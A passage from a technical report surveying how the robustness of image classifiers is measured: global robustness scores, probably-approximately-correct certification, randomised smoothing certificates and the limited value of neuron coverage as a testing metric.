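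Estimating the probability to within about one percentage point takes 10,000 samples, and each sample needs its own proof of local robustness. At a minute per proof, that would take about a week for each digit, so Fijalkow and Gupta did not attempt it. Instead, they measured how often classifiers label generated images correctly when z is left unchanged. Eight classifiers that all scored above 99% on the MNIST test set scored between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Searches for a small change in z that alters the label succeeded in less than a minute.

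Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, object that generators discard fine pixel detail, so a search over z misses ordinary adversarial examples. The search may also change an image so much that its true class changes. They define global robustness as an average of noise success rates over regions of the input space. Each region's rate is the share of its points that get the right label, and it is weighted by how often real inputs fall in that region. Calculating this average takes too much computation, so in experiments they use weighted accuracy on attacked images instead.

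An average can also hide inputs on which a network is weak. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, by Ruan, Wu and colleagues, defines global robustness as the mean robust radius over a test set drawn independently from the input distribution, and calculates provable bounds on it. The radius is measured in changed pixels. A network with a mean of five might withstand five changed pixels on every image, or nine on half the images and one on the rest.

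### A score for each class

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, turn the (delta, epsilon) definition into a score for each label ℓ. In this report's notation, which reverses their letters, the score is

$$\Pr\big[\, |C(N, x_1, \ell) - C(N, x_2, \ell)| < \varepsilon \,\big]$$

where x₁ comes from a labelled set that represents the input space and x₂ from the ball of radius delta around x₁. For each image, an earlier tool called RoMA samples nearby points, fits a normal distribution to the scores of wrong labels, and reads the failure probability from its tail. gRoMA then averages the results over the images that the network labels correctly.

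The test used an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 100 images per class, with a delta of 0.04 and an epsilon of 0.07. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and each class took less than 21 minutes. These scores are success rates under random noise, and a network can score above 99.5% even if almost every image has an adversarial example close to it. They therefore do not contradict the 0.0% robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at the smaller delta of 0.031.

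The stated error limits are also weaker than they look. Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average when every value lies in a known range. Scores here can range from 0 to 1, and for that range 100 images give no useful limit on the chance of an error above five percentage points. The paper puts this chance below 0.16% by assuming that all scores lie within five standard deviations of those observed, which excludes the rare, very weak images that a safety engineer would worry about. Even then, the best and worst classes differ by only 0.39 points, so a five-point margin is too wide to support a ranking of classes.

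The score also depends on the researchers' choice of images. For the airplane class, they used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, a type that also appears in the training data, so the 99.91% may not apply to other aircraft.

### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, estimate the vulnerable share among inputs that the network classifies confidently. If ρ(X) is the robust radius at a random input X, they require

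$$\Pr\big[\,\rho(X) < \delta \;\big|\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \tau \,\big] < \eta$$

This relaxes the confidence-based definition of Athavale and colleagues by letting a small share of confident inputs fail.

The tester draws inputs from the data distribution, estimates the robust radius at each and records it with the softmax confidence. On a plot of radius against confidence, the counterexamples for a given delta and τ fill one corner: low radius, high confidence. A large enough random sample will, with high probability, place at least one point in every such corner that holds more than a share q of all inputs. If a corner contains no sampled point, its share is therefore below q. A sample of size s achieves this with probability at least 1 − α if

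$$s \ge \frac{2}{q \ln 2}\Big( \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\big(1 - e^{-sq/8}\big) \Big)$$

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so a large photograph needs no more samples than a small digit.

The main experiments set q to 0.0001 and α to 0.005, which requires 989,534 samples. If at least 1% of inputs reach the confidence τ, the vulnerable share among them is below 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. This bound holds with 99% confidence, because estimating how many inputs reach τ adds another 0.005 chance of error. The sample covers every combination of delta and τ at once. A tester who fixed one delta and one τ in advance would need only about 53,000 clean samples for the same q and α. For a new input, a user can look up the smallest radius among sampled inputs with at least the same confidence, though the new input may be one of the exceptions that are vulnerable within that radius.

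The guarantee depends on the method used to estimate the radius. If that method is PGD, the guarantee limits only how often PGD would succeed within delta, and a better attack could succeed more often. With the sound verifier auto_LiRPA, the guarantee covers all attacks within delta. Verification takes longer than PGD, so Blohm and colleagues used 31,635 samples and accepted a vulnerable share of up to 5%.

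The theorem also needs independent draws from the real distribution. The researchers imitated these by adding Gaussian noise to held-out images, so a CIFAR-10 sample contained about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 photographs. They prove that if the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the sampled and real distributions, the 1% limit becomes

$$\frac{0.0001 + \Lambda}{0.01 - \Lambda}$$

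This is 12% when Λ is 0.001 and more than 100% when Λ is 0.005. Natural images and noisy copies of them probably differ by much more than that, so the formal guarantee is unlikely to carry over to clean photographs.

The test on unseen images provides better evidence. In 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks, the test images were consistent with the guarantee. In the worst run on the largest network (9.5 million parameters), 1.7% of test images above some confidence level fell short of the guaranteed radius, when only 1% was permitted. The method therefore seems to describe typical inputs well on networks far too large for a global proof.

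### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also produce a guarantee against every change within a radius, if the user replaces the classifier. Randomised smoothing turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the label that f is most likely to give the result.

Suppose f gives the noisy input its most likely label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g keeps its label for every change with an L2 size below

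$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues find the base classifier that is easiest to defeat among those that label 90% of the noisy inputs A. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the adversary's change. The boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64, to leave 90% of the noisy inputs on A's side. The probability of A falls as x moves towards the boundary, and is one half when x reaches it. Any other base classifier with the same probabilities is at least as hard to defeat. The radius is also the largest that anyone can guarantee from p_A and p_B alone.

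The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it gives no robustness guarantee to a developer who certifies g and then deploys f. Suppose the input is a single number, and f gives label B between x + 0.001 and x + 0.127 and label A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, the noise lands in that interval just under 10% of the time. The certified radius of 0.64 is correct for g, which always returns A, but f changes its label at a distance of 0.001. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also treats verifying the base classifier and verifying the smoothed one as separate tasks.

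Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy samples to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p_A, and they set p_B to one minus that limit. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The chance that a certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%. Fewer samples can also give a useful certificate. If the tester guesses the label from separate samples and 1,000 further samples all give that label, then p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. For σ = 0.5, this certifies g within an L2 distance of 1.37. The tester generates the noise, so the method needs no assumption about the distribution of real inputs.

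The table gives results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

In 2019, no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but destroys detail that the classifier needs, even though Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on noisy images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Labelling one from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images, and an adversary may be able to make it abstain more often.

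The certificates are for L2 changes and give little protection against L-infinity changes. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers L-infinity changes of only 0.5/388, or about a third of one level on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The usual L-infinity test on ImageNet allows changes of four levels.

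### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests execute, since a bug in a line that never runs will go unnoticed. This measure is little use for a neural network, because processing a single image runs nearly all of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. The full MNIST test set covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In an example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020), raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces coverage of a six-neuron network from 67% to 17%.

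High coverage can be very easy to reach. In the two-input network used above to illustrate local proofs, the single input (0.8, 0.2) activates both ReLUs, which gives 100% coverage of the hidden nodes. A change of 0.16 to the input (0.5, 0.5) can still change its label, and the test does not show this because coverage counts neurons one at a time, while the label depends on all of them together.

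Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They modified two standard attacks to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to accompany less natural images, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. The researchers caution that these results are correlations and do not show that coverage is useless.

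Other studies mostly agree. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found weak negative correlations, from −0.16 to −0.29, between neuron coverage and CLEVER scores, although CLEVER is an unreliable measure. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes of coverage-based testing probably came from its search for adversarial inputs, not from the coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an earlier study by Yan and colleagues also cast doubt on whether coverage criteria are useful for testing networks.

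Piat and colleagues tried coverage as a training goal. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 13% to 28%, while training on PGD examples raised it to 71%. When they added a coverage goal to the attack, the attack became much weaker, and the ordinary network's accuracy was 79% instead of 13%.

Researchers have since proposed more elaborate criteria, but these also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises one called NLC because adding tests can lower its score, and because the score depends on the order of the tests. Huang and colleagues mention a more modest use for coverage, guiding testers towards a wider variety of adversarial examples. Coverage then helps testers choose what to test next, but the evidence about robustness still comes from the tests themselves.
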